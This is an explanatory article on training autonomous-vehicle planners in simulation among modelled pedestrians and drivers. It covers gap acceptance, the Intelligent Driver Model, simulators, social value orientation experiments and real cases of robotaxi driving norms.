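# Training autonomous vehicle planners among simulated human-like pedestrians and drivers

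## Why planners are trained among simulated people

Several programs share the work of driving an autonomous vehicle. A perception system turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a list of surrounding objects. The planner uses that list, a map and a route to decide where the vehicle should go and how fast. A controller then converts the decision into steering, throttle and braking. Some planners follow hand-written rules, or search for the path that scores best under a formula engineers designed. Others learn from data and practice. Much of that practice takes place in computer simulations, where the behavior of simulated pedestrians, cyclists and drivers shapes how the planner drives.

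### One crossing, two decisions

A car travelling at 36 km/h approaches a crossing without traffic lights, where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. The car should brake if the pedestrian is about to step out, but braking wastes time if the pedestrian is going to wait. The pedestrian must also predict what the car will do, because stepping out is dangerous unless the car slows down.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, model such an encounter as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. They express every outcome in seconds. Suppose that yielding delays either party by 2 seconds, and that a collision is as bad as a 100-second delay. (They programmed the 100-second figure into their test vehicle. It comes from earlier experiments and is far lower than anyone would accept for a real injury.) Each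 party does best to go if certain that the other will yield, and to yield if certain that the other will go. The two choices are equally good when the other party has a 2 per cent chance of going, because the expected loss from going is then 2 per cent of 100 seconds, which equals the 2 seconds lost by yielding.

This arithmetic explains why a planner cannot simply give way to everyone. If a car always yields, pedestrians have no reason to wait, so they learn to step in front of it every time and the car makes no progress. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Real encounters also last several seconds, and the full model repeats the choice at every step, with both parties becoming more likely to yield as they get closer. To handle the crossing well, a planner therefore needs to predict accurately how a pedestrian will respond to each action it might take.

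### What real roads and recordings cannot supply

A planner could acquire that expectation most directly by trying things out on real streets. At the crossing, it would sometimes have to drive on to find out when pedestrians give way. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, mention a child running into the road as a scene too dangerous to stage. A second obstacle is the amount of practice needed. Their own trial-and-error planner trained on the equivalent of 12 days of nonstop driving, which they considered little for this method. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. In eight to ten days of computing, one planner gathered 57 years of driving experience and the other 630.

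Recordings of human driving are safe to use and plentiful. The nuPlan dataset alone holds 1,282 hours from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. But each recording contains only one course of events. If a driver slowed down 25 metres before a crossing and the pedestrian then walked across, the recording does not show what the pedestrian would have done if the driver had kept going or braked a second later. The planner needs these comparisons in order to choose. A large dataset helps somewhat, since it contains similar encounters in which drivers acted differently. It helps least in rare, safety-critical situations because, as Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, data-driven models have too few observations of them.

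Researchers use human proxies, simulated agents that stand in for real people, to predict what a pedestrian at a crossing would do if the car held its speed. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the model used to simulate the pedestrian.

### How a planner learns

A learned planner is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. For the crossing, the input might be the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and the output "brake at 1.33 metres per second squared, steer straight". In practice the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers. The two Tartu planners have about 600,000 of these each.

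Imitation learning trains a planner's policy to copy recorded human behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses pairs of a situation and the action a human driver took in it. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as minimising the average mismatch between the policy's action and the human's over all pairs. A policy trained this way will slow down for a pedestrian roughly where human drivers did. But if it brakes slightly late, it will be closer to the crossing and moving faster than the drivers in the data ever were. It then has no examples to guide its next action, so another error becomes more likely. This drift away from the training data is called covariate shift.

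Reinforcement learning does not require human examples. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward over time. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 points for each waypoint a vehicle reaches on its route. At the strictest setting, they deduct 1 point for hitting another vehicle, plus 0.1 points for every metre per second of speed. A collision at 10 metres per second therefore loses 2 points, as much as eight waypoints earn. Smaller terms penalise harsh acceleration and reward keeping to the lane. The reward has no term for making a pedestrian jump back onto the kerb, so a policy loses no points for doing this if nobody is hit.

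Formally, such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process. The decision-maker sees the true state of the world only in part and with errors. It chooses an action based on what it sees, the state changes, it receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on what came before.

Wang and colleagues describe their simulated pedestrian in these terms:

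- The state includes the position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle in the scene.
- The observation covers only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and the pedestrian's estimates of their distance contain random error.
- The actions are to stop, walk, run or step back, with a new choice every 0.3 seconds.
- The reward is 40 points for reaching the other side and minus 120 for being hit. Time costs 0.2 points a second, so a wait of ten seconds costs 2 points.

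The planner can measure how far a pedestrian stands from the kerb, but the pedestrian's intention is part of the hidden state, so the planner has to infer it from the pedestrian's movement.

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the agents and learn from one another. Sisask and colleagues place 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square and let a single policy drive all the moving ones. The method produces interactive traffic without any human data. However, if the same policy controlled both the car and the pedestrian at a crossing, the copies would settle on some way of sharing the road, and nothing in the procedure would ensure that it matched human behaviour. This problem does not arise with pedestrians in the Tartu simulation, because they take no part in the self-play and cross along fixed paths.

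### Replayed and reactive traffic

A planner can score well on recordings and still drive badly. In an open-loop test, the simulated car follows the recorded path whatever the planner proposes, and researchers measure how close the proposals come to what the human driver did. Errors can build up as they would on a road only in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's actions take effect. If the planner brakes late, it ends up too close to whatever is ahead and has to continue from there.

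Simulation also requires a rule for how the other agents move once the planner departs from the recording. The simplest is log replay, which moves them along their recorded paths whatever the planner does. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes nuPlan, notes that such a simulation quickly diverges when the planner acts differently from the recorded driver. Suppose the ego vehicle, the one the planner controls, stops for the pedestrian where the human driver rolled through. The recorded car behind it keeps going and hits it, and the simulator registers a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

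Reactive agents solve this by changing their behaviour in response to the ego vehicle. The usual choice for drivers is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which the physicists Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. They designed it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, with a single lane and no overtaking. It sets a driver's acceleration as follows:

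acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d / s)² ]

d = s₀ + v × T + (v × Δv) / (2 × √(a × b))

In the first formula, the term with v₀ lets the driver accelerate freely at low speed and less as the desired speed approaches. The term with d makes the driver brake when the actual gap, s, is small compared with the desired gap, d. In the second formula, the desired gap grows with speed, and grows further when the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for planners, uses the values below.

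| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v | the driver's present speed | varies |
| Δv | closing speed: own speed minus that of the vehicle ahead | varies |
| s | distance from bumper to bumper | varies |
| v₀ | desired speed | 15 m/s |
| s₀ | gap kept at a standstill | 1 m |
| T | time gap kept to the vehicle ahead | 1.5 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 3 m/s² |
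| δ | how abruptly acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

Suppose a car has stopped at the crossing to let the pedestrian pass, and an IDM driver approaches from 30 metres behind at 10 metres per second. The closing speed is also 10 metres per second. The desired gap is 1 + 15 + 100 / (2 × √3), or about 44.9 metres, well above the actual 30. The speed term is (10/15)⁴, about 0.20, and the gap term is (44.9/30)², about 2.24. The acceleration is therefore 1 − 0.20 − 2.24, or about −1.4 metres per second squared. This is moderate braking, which grows firmer as the gap shrinks. If the car ahead were also moving at 10 metres per second, the desired gap would be only 16 metres, and the driver would accelerate at about 0.5 metres per second squared.

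The formula is simple and produces sensible behaviour when one car follows another, but it responds only to what is directly ahead in the lane. It has no term for a person waiting at the kerb, so an IDM driver will not slow down to let anyone cross unless a programmer adds a rule. Drivers with identical settings also react identically, so they lack the variation seen among real drivers. Many researchers now replace the formula with driver models learned from recordings.

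### What the main simulators do with pedestrians

Four simulators are common in this field, and they serve different purposes. CARLA, from 2017, renders streets in detail and supports the development of a complete driving system, including cameras. Its pedestrians wander through town using a map that favours pavements and marked crossings, though they may cross anywhere. They are reactive in the limited sense that they try to avoid vehicles, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe no attempt to match how people judge a gap in traffic.

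nuPlan is a benchmark for planners, which starts each test from a recorded city scene. It offers log replay or reactive traffic, but the reactive mode applies only to vehicles, which follow the IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the log. Karnchanachari and colleagues explain that the behaviour of these road users is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The explanation is candid, and the difficulty is real. Its effect is that the crossing has only one responsive side. The pedestrian steps out at the recorded second whether the ego vehicle is early, late or already stationary. Such a pedestrian can teach a planner to avoid a moving obstacle, but it cannot teach the planner that slowing down invites people to cross. An update by Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaces the IDM vehicles with learned reactive agents. It does so only for the agents that interact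 most with the ego vehicle, and leaves the rest on log replay.

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, also starts from recorded scenes. It is built for speed and can advance a scene more than a thousand times a second on a graphics processor, which makes large-scale training practical. It includes log replay and an IDM agent. Users can attach their own models to any agent, including pedestrians, and need to do so if they want pedestrians that react.

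PufferDrive, which is built for reinforcement learning through self-play, is even faster. Distelzweig and colleagues report that it runs simulation steps roughly 9,000 times as fast as nuPlan. They list it among the simulators without pedestrians or cyclists, and their extension adds both as replayed recordings.

The fastest simulators, which make learning by trial and error practical, have the least responsive pedestrians. A planner can train in them for centuries of simulated time without encountering a pedestrian who reacts to it.

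### Training and testing

Simulated people serve two purposes, and a model that suits one may not suit the other. In training, the planner learns partly from their behaviour and adapts to any regularity in it, including regularities that real people lack. They must also require little computation, since training takes millions of encounters, and be varied enough that the planner does not tune itself to one type of person.

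In testing, simulated people help measure how well a planner drives. Testing requires far fewer encounters than training, so it can use slower, more detailed models. It may also require unusual ones, such as the "suicidal" pedestrian models Wang and colleagues mention, which researchers use to put a planner in dangerous situations. These models test whether the car can stop in time, but a planner trained only among them would presumably learn to drive very slowly past every kerb.

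Training and testing also need different models of simulated people. If both use the same model, a planner may score well because it drives well, or only because it has learned how that model behaves. To distinguish these possibilities, Fu and colleagues trained planners in either replayed or IDM traffic and tested each planner in both. Distelzweig and colleagues test each planner in eight kinds of traffic, from log replay to drivers with deliberately aggressive or cautious styles. However, pedestrians do not respond to the planner in either design.

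## Deciding what socially compatible driving means

Before training starts, a developer has to decide what the planner should learn besides avoiding collisions, since a car could avoid them all by staying parked. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, define the aim as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' social expectations where interests conflict, for example at a roundabout or a junction without traffic lights. Socially compatible driving in this sense is safe, predictable to other people, and consistent with their expectations about giving way and taking turns.

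That definition leaves a good deal open, because people disagree about what a driver ought to do. A developer could hold the planner to any of four standards:

- **Law:** what the traffic rules require.
- **Custom:** what drivers typically do.
- **Expectation:** what other road users count on a driver to do.
- **Welfare:** what would be best for everyone involved, counting delay, danger and discomfort.

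Stopping at a red light satisfies all four, but in many ordinary situations they conflict. If the developer doesn't decide which should take priority, the training method tends to determine it by default. Imitation learning teaches customary driving, including its illegal habits, while reinforcement learning teaches whatever behavior the reward function favors.

### Rolling stops

Some drivers slow to walking pace at a stop sign, look around and carry on without stopping. In October 2020 Tesla added this behaviour to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Tesla described the feature in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A car could pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h), but only if the driver had switched the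 feature on, visibility was good, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise the car stopped completely.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to recall 53,822 cars to disable the rolling-stop feature with a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the feature. But rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most US states, as the car news site Motor Authority pointed out.

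Rolling stops are customary in at least some places, but people have mixed expectations about whether robotaxis should make them. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident interviewed in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), says she makes rolling stops herself when it is safe. She does not want to sit behind a robotaxi that stops fully in an empty neighbourhood, but she does not entirely trust it to judge the risk.

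Tesla had a reasonable argument on welfare grounds, since a rolling stop with nobody near saves a few seconds and endangers no one. The argument's weak point is the word "detect", because the cameras can miss a cyclist. Unlike one human driver's oversight, a flaw in shared software can repeat that mistake in thousands of cars.

The regulator treated the law as binding even in good conditions. In February 2023 it announced another recall, of 362,758 Teslas, and Fortune (2023) listed failing to come to a complete stop among the reasons. A developer who trains a planner on recorded driving therefore has to find the rolling stops and remove or penalise them, or the planner will copy them.

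### A pedestrian waiting at the kerb

Traffic codes differ on what a driver must do for a pedestrian still standing on the pavement. Customs vary too, and the pedestrian has to guess from the car's movement whether it will yield. The best choice for everyone involved depends on details such as how long the pedestrian has waited and how many cars are queuing behind. A planner that always stops leads to the freezing robot problem, in which the car gets stuck waiting, even though stopping looks like the safe choice.

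Waymo's robotaxis have become less deferential. In a radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo used to let the other driver go every time. By late 2025 the cars were more likely to take their turn. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

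Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, noticed the change on a crossing when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. Nobody was hurt, and plenty of human drivers do the same, but it startled Schreiber because he expected something different from a Waymo. People base their expectations of a particular kind of vehicle on how it has behaved before, so a software update can surprise them for a while even if it makes the car match human driving customs perfectly.

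Ludwick also gave an example in which traffic rules conflict. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but behind a stopped delivery truck they cannot obey both rules. Most people go around, and Waymo's cars now do too. Following custom is reasonable in this case, but it does not excuse every violation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it.

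These reports come from a few witnesses. Waymo confirmed the general aim, declined to discuss particular incidents, and said that it designs its cars to stop fully at stop signs. The company also reports that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but this figure doesn't measure courtesy. It is unclear from the coverage how engineers made the cars more assertive, or whether they used simulated people to do so.

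### Merging into a dense queue

When a car needs to move into a full lane to reach its exit, the drivers already in that lane normally have priority. A planner that follows this rule strictly will wait for a gap that may never open. Human drivers edge over, signal and watch for someone to hold back. Most expect to let a car in now and then but resent one that forces its way in. Letting one car in delays the driver behind by a second or two, while a car stranded at the end of its lane can hold up everyone.

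Some planners have the same difficulty built into their design. *MPCFormer* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) describes planners that first predict where the other vehicles will go and then choose a path that avoids them. Such a planner always has to yield because it treats the other drivers' paths as fixed. It cannot account for the possibility that a driver might slow down if the autonomous vehicle signalled and moved over.

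Newer planners calculate how others will respond to each possible action. In a simulation that required several lane changes to reach an exit, Hu and colleagues' planner succeeded in 94.67 per cent of attempts and collided in 0.5 per cent, against 21.25 per cent for a planner trained by reinforcement learning. But success here means only reaching the exit, so the score does not reflect whether the planner squeezed other drivers. The same calculation allows a car to speed up and close a gap so that nobody else can use it. If real drivers react differently from the ones the planner assumes, the manoeuvre can end in an unforeseen conflict.

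### Abrupt braking

Excessive caution can be unsafe as well as annoying. In May 2024 the US regulator opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two reports of motorcycles rear-ending Zoox cars that had braked suddenly, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Hard braking by a robotaxi can put a rider behind it at risk. Suppose a robotaxi and a motorcycle 15 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). If the robotaxi brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 14 metres, so the rider has about 29 metres to stop. A rider who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 34 metres. If the robotaxi had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the rider would have had about 52 metres.

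People inside the cars have been hurt too. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting on US workplace safety data, cites at least 24 reports from 2024 and 2025 of injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles. Zoox test drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. The count covers only test drivers, and an injury rate can't be calculated from it without the distance driven.

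The causes also differ. Zoox drivers blamed objects that the system detected wrongly, which a better definition of social driving would not fix. In another case, a Waymo braked hard for children in its path, and the test driver needed 175 days off work. Braking hard may have been right by all four standards. But a reward that counts only collisions with whatever is ahead won't penalize the planner for a hard stop, even though one can injure the person in the seat and a rider behind.

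### What specialists want

Dong and colleagues interviewed ten specialists from research institutes, consultancies, carmakers and government. These specialists also considered current automated vehicles too defensive, and poor at reading informal signals such as a wave or a driver slowing down to offer the right of way. They thought the vehicles coped badly with assertive drivers and could not adapt to the driving customs of different countries. Dong and colleagues add that human drivers may exploit a defensive car by driving more aggressively around it, so a target that suits today's traffic may need revising as people adapt.

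The team then asked 90 professionals in 29 countries to rate nine capabilities from 1 to 7. Anticipating what others intend to do had the highest average, 6.29, followed by balancing several goals at once, at 5.76. All nine averages exceeded 4.8, but this is weak support for any one capability because the researchers had taken the list from their own proposed design. The answers to a separate question were more useful. Respondents considered adapting to local culture and norms the hardest of six capabilities for engineers to express in mathematics.

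Most respondents worked in Europe or China. Only one lived in the United States, where the Tesla, Waymo and Zoox cases took place. The respondents were also professionals, so their answers are a poor guide to what a pedestrian in any particular city expects.

Customers may want something different. Dong and colleagues describe an online study by Joo and Kim about how a car should act when a collision is unavoidable. Participants judged it more ethical to minimise total harm, but they trusted cars that put the passengers first and would pay more for them. If people feel the same way about giving way in everyday traffic, a company that follows its buyers' preferences will build a planner that favours passengers more than the public would choose.

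### Reward terms and human reactions

Once developers have chosen a target, they can write it into the planner's reward, for example by deducting points when a pedestrian has to step back. Or they can leave the reward alone and fill the simulation with human-like agents whose reactions make unsocial driving less successful. If the ego vehicle cuts in too tightly, the driver behind may refuse to open the gap or may brake too late, and the ego vehicle loses time or crashes. The second approach spares developers from listing every courtesy in advance.

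Training a planner among simulated drivers and pedestrians works only if they respond as real people would. If the simulated drivers always brake in time, the planner can cut in without consequence and can learn to force people to give way.

Even perfectly realistic simulated agents would not teach a planner everything about socially compatible driving. Real pedestrians step back from a car that keeps coming, so a planner can arrive sooner by frightening them. On real streets, this kind of driving later leads to complaints, police stops or a recall, but none of these happens within a few seconds of simulated driving. Human reactions can therefore teach a planner to avoid behaviour that people refuse to put up with. The developer still needs a term in the reward to discourage behaviour that people resent but give in to.

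### Social value orientation

Such a term needs a weight, because the planner has to trade its own progress against someone else's. Many researchers borrow one from social psychology. Social value orientation, or SVO, describes how much a person values other people's welfare compared with their own. It takes the form of an angle, φ:

U = r_self cos φ + r_other sin φ

U is the total the planner tries to maximise, r_self is its own reward, and r_other is the other person's reward. Only the planner's own reward counts at an angle of 0 degrees, and only the other person's counts at 90 degrees.

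Suppose going first gives the car +3 and the pedestrian −4, because the pedestrian has to step back and wait. If the car waits, both get 0. The car goes when 3 cos φ − 4 sin φ is greater than 0, which happens when tan φ is below 3/4, or φ is below about 37 degrees.

| φ | Weight on the car | Weight on the pedestrian | U if the car goes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | go |
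| 20° | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.45 | go |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.64 | −0.27 | wait |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | −1.96 | wait |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | −3.42 | wait |

At 45 degrees the weights are equal, so the car goes only when going raises the combined reward. This setting matches the welfare standard for an encounter between two parties. Others, such as passengers or the drivers behind, count only if the developer includes them in the rewards.

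The effect of the angle depends on the rewards it weights. If stepping back lost the pedestrian 1 point instead of 4, the car would go at any angle below about 72 degrees. Someone has to decide how many points a pedestrian's wait or fright is worth, because the formula doesn't set those values. The formula also leaves out the law and people's expectations, so with the same rewards it gives the same answer on a marked crossing where the pedestrian has priority as on an open stretch of road. A developer who wants the car to respect that priority must add a rule or a penalty.

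### Training cars with different values of φ

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) tested how the angle affects a planner that learns by trial and error. They simulated a straight road 60 metres long and 6 metres wide, with one car and one pedestrian whose goal was to cross. The pedestrian was a reactive agent that took account of the car's distance, speed and acceleration before stepping out. The planner received the car's speed and the pedestrian's position and velocity as inputs, and it controlled only the car's acceleration.

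The car's own reward gave 40 points for reaching the end of the road and took away 100 for a collision, and a further penalty discouraged dawdling. The pedestrian's reward grew with walking speed towards the far side, but it counted only while the pedestrian was crossing in front of the car. It shrank when the two were close together, so the car gained little by stopping very close to the pedestrian. Apart from this distance adjustment, the term measures progress rather than comfort, so a pedestrian who hurries across in alarm adds about as much to the car's reward as one who strolls.

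The researchers trained planners at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, using two standard learning algorithms at each angle, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each of the ten planners trained for about two and a half hours. The researchers then tested each planner in 1,000 encounters with the reactive pedestrian and 1,000 with a pedestrian who crossed without noticing the car.

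None of the planners hit anyone, and their driving styles differed as the formula predicts. In the plotted example encounters, the car with φ at 0 degrees accelerated to stop the pedestrian from crossing, while the car with φ at 80 degrees slowed early to encourage the pedestrian to cross. The average closest distance between car and pedestrian increased with φ. The training algorithm also affected driving style, since planners trained with SAC tended to stop much earlier than those trained with PPO.

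At 0 degrees, the selfish planner stopped for the inattentive pedestrian, who walked out without looking, because a collision carried a 100-point penalty. It cut off only the pedestrian who was paying attention and could be relied on to wait. In this case, the pedestrian's realistic reaction made selfish driving advantageous.

The pedestrian's caution also interfered with learning the behaviour that the reward was meant to encourage. When the researchers trained with the reactive pedestrian from the start, every planner became aggressive, even at angles close to 90 degrees. The pedestrian seldom stepped out in front of a moving car, so the planner rarely learned that braking could earn the pedestrian's share of the reward. Crosato and colleagues solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training. The planner learned to brake, and after the switch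 it kept braking long enough to learn that this also encouraged the cautious pedestrian to cross.

Crosato, Wei and colleagues had run a simpler version of the experiment in 2021, described in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*. They trained nine planners with SVO angles between 0 and 80 degrees and tested each in 100 encounters. The car's behaviour changed noticeably only from about 30 degrees upwards. At 50 degrees, where the planner gave both parties similar weight, the car hesitated, the simulated pedestrian hesitated in response, and the two reached an impasse. The pedestrian could not predict what the car would do. A planner can therefore give weight to a pedestrian's progress and still lack the predictability that social compatibility requires.

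Both experiments simulated a single pedestrian with no other traffic, and the planner was given the pedestrian's position rather than having to detect it from camera images. Changing the angle meant switching to a separately trained planner. The researchers used plots of the cars' paths to judge how human the driving looked. They had not yet tested the cars with human pedestrians, and named a virtual reality study that would do so as their next step.

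## Building simulated pedestrians

In the experiments on social value orientation, a car trained with a reckless pedestrian learned different habits than one trained with a cautious pedestrian, even with the same reward. A developer therefore has to choose the simulated pedestrians as carefully as the reward. The options range from pedestrians that follow a few fixed rules to ones that learn to cross by trial and error, with eyesight and reflexes about as limited as a person's.

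### Scripted walkers

CARLA, the street simulator, sends each walker to a random destination and gives it a short script for crossing roads. When the route leaves the pavement, CARLA's *WalkerManager.cpp* schedules a stop at the kerb. CARLA's *WalkerEvent.cpp* contains the rules for that stop:

1. The walker stands still while the nearest traffic light shows green or yellow to cars.
2. When the light is red, the walker checks for a vehicle within a distance of 6, presumably metres, in the direction of the far kerb.
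3. If there is no vehicle, the walker sets off. Otherwise it waits and checks again.
4. After 60 seconds without an opening, it picks a new random destination.

These rules need almost no computing time, and a developer can read them in a minute. But the check uses only distance and direction, not speed or time to arrival. A car at 36 km/h covers 6 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a walker that relied on this rule alone could step out in front of a car 7 metres away. The search for a traffic light has no distance limit, so at a crossing without lights the walker obeys the closest light on the map.

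Once the walker is on the road, the script doesn't stop it again, although CARLA's crowd software still tries to steer walkers clear of vehicles. Developers can also use CARLA's *Navigation.h* to set the probability that a walker is allowed to cross roads. This changes how many walkers cross, but not how they judge the traffic.

### Social forces

Another family of models comes from physics. In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that people walk as if forces were pushing and pulling them:

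dw/dt = (v₀e − v) / τ + Σ f_people + Σ f_borders + Σ f_attractions + random variation

The left side is the rate at which the pedestrian's preferred velocity, w, changes. The first term on the right draws the actual velocity, v, towards the desired speed, v₀, in the direction of the destination, e, at a rate set by the time τ. The next two terms add up the pushes from other people and from walls or kerbs. These pushes grow steeply at close range. The fourth term adds the pull of things like friends and shop windows. Anything outside a field of view 200 degrees wide has half the usual influence.

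Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 metres per second and a τ of 0.5 seconds, so a pedestrian starting from rest with nothing in the way initially accelerates at about 2.7 metres per second squared. With their values, a wall repels a pedestrian at 0.3 metres per second squared from 1 metre away and at 4.1 from half a metre. A pedestrian whose destination was directly behind the wall would stop about 0.6 metres in front of it.

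With many pedestrians, the equation produces two patterns that nobody programmed and that also occur in real crowds. On a simulated walkway 10 metres wide, people heading in opposite directions formed about four lanes. At a narrow door, one group passed through until pressure from the other side stopped it, and then the other group went through.

Helbing and Molnár point out that these patterns involve no strategy, because their pedestrians react automatically. Automatic reactions work in a crowd but are a weakness at a road crossing, where a person has to predict whether a car will stop. The 1995 model has no vehicles. A developer could add a repulsive force from cars, but if it depended only on distance, it would hold a pedestrian back from a car that had stopped to let them cross.

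Traffic modellers who combine walking models with vehicles usually get round this by adding separate rules for where and when pedestrians start to cross, according to the survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020). The forces then determine how people walk, but the moment they step out is again scripted.

### Recorded and generated movement

Scripted pedestrians also move unlike people, gliding along straight lines and never waving, stumbling or turning back to look at something. Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) addressed this in *HABIT* by importing recordings of real human movement into CARLA. They started with about 30,000 clips, mostly from motion-capture studios. A keyword search for walking and similar movements narrowed these to 5,108, and a visual check reduced them to 4,730.

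Each HABIT pedestrian stands at the roadside, gesturing or looking around, until the ego vehicle comes close. The simulator then plays a clip in which the person crosses, starts to cross, or stays on the pavement. Software reroutes the pedestrian around walls and parked cars but not around moving vehicles, because the benchmark is meant to record collisions with them.

Three driving systems that had few or no collisions on CARLA's standard test had many here. InterFuser, which had hit nobody on that test, had 5.24 collisions per kilometre, and the other two had more than 7. These rates overstate the danger on a real street, where people jump out of the way. But InterFuser also made mistakes that the simulated pedestrians' failure to dodge cannot explain. When every pedestrian stood idle, 64 per cent of its braking was for people who were not crossing. When they all crossed from the left,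 it kept predicting that they would walk the other way, and collisions rose to 8.35 per kilometre. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in its training data.

*Trace and Pace* (Rempe, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-part system that generates new movement instead of replaying clips. The first part, TRACE, plans a person's path for the next 5 seconds, based on their last 3 seconds of movement, the paths of nearby pedestrians and a map. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in 100 small steps until a realistic path remains. At each step, the software can nudge the path towards a goal that the user sets, such as reaching a point or staying with a group. In one test, nudging paths away from collisions cut the rate at which pedestrians bumped into each other from 13 per cent to zero.

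The second part, PACER, moves a simulated body with weight and joints along the path. It learned through reinforcement learning to stay on the path, save energy and move like people in motion-capture recordings. It can climb stairs and control bodies of different shapes. TRACE plans a new path every 2 seconds, starting from the body's current position.

The results look natural, and a developer can direct them closely. But TRACE ignores cars. If a developer places a goal on the far kerb, the figure will walk there whether or not a car is coming. TRACE also takes 1 to 3 seconds to produce a single path for one person, which is too slow for training runs with millions of encounters.

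### Judging a gap

HABIT and TRACE therefore leave out the decision that most affects an approaching car, which is whether to enter a gap in traffic. Researchers call this decision gap acceptance, whether a pedestrian or a driver makes it, and usually relate it to the time to arrival, the approaching vehicle's distance divided by its speed.

Wang and colleagues review field studies and experiments on when pedestrians cross in front of cars. People accept a gap more often when the next car will take longer to arrive, and they accept shorter gaps after a long wait. Some studies find that, for the same arrival time, people step out more often in front of faster cars. A car 4 seconds away is 20 metres off at 5 metres per second but 40 metres off at 10, so people may be relying partly on distance. When a car is giving way, pedestrians set off sooner if it approaches slowly or stops further back.

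The traditional gap-acceptance model is a statistical formula fitted to such observations. Camara and colleagues describe it as giving the probability that someone will cross, based on the gap and on factors such as age, gender, waiting time and the number of people waiting. The model is useful for estimating how many people will cross, but it treats crossing as a single yes-or-no choice and does not cover what a pedestrian does halfway across when the car turns out to be closer than expected.

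### Learning to cross with human limits

A newer approach draws on computational rationality, the theory that people act about as well as their limited perception, thought and movement allow. The modeller specifies those limits and a reward, then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that earns a high reward within the limits, rather than writing rules or copying recordings. If the limits and the reward are right, human habits should appear without anyone programming them. The method needs few recordings, which helps with rare and dangerous encounters. But a mistake in the limits or the reward can make the pedestrian's behaviour wrong in every situation.

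Two recent studies apply the theory. Wang and colleagues, led from Aalto University in Finland, trained a simulated pedestrian in busy city traffic. A different Wang led the other study at the University of Leeds, *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025), which trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together.

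Both models give the pedestrian imperfect eyesight. They assume that a person judges a car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears. A small error in that angle hardly matters when the car is near but matters a great deal when it is far away. For a pedestrian standing at the crossing point, the Leeds formula for the typical error in distance is approximately:

error = D × [1 − h / (D × tan(arctan(h / D) + ν))]

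D is the car's distance, h is the pedestrian's eye height of 1.6 metres, and ν is the typical error in the angle. If ν is 0.01 radians, the low end of the range used in training, the error is 0.6 metres for a car 10 metres away and nearly 5 metres for one 30 metres away.

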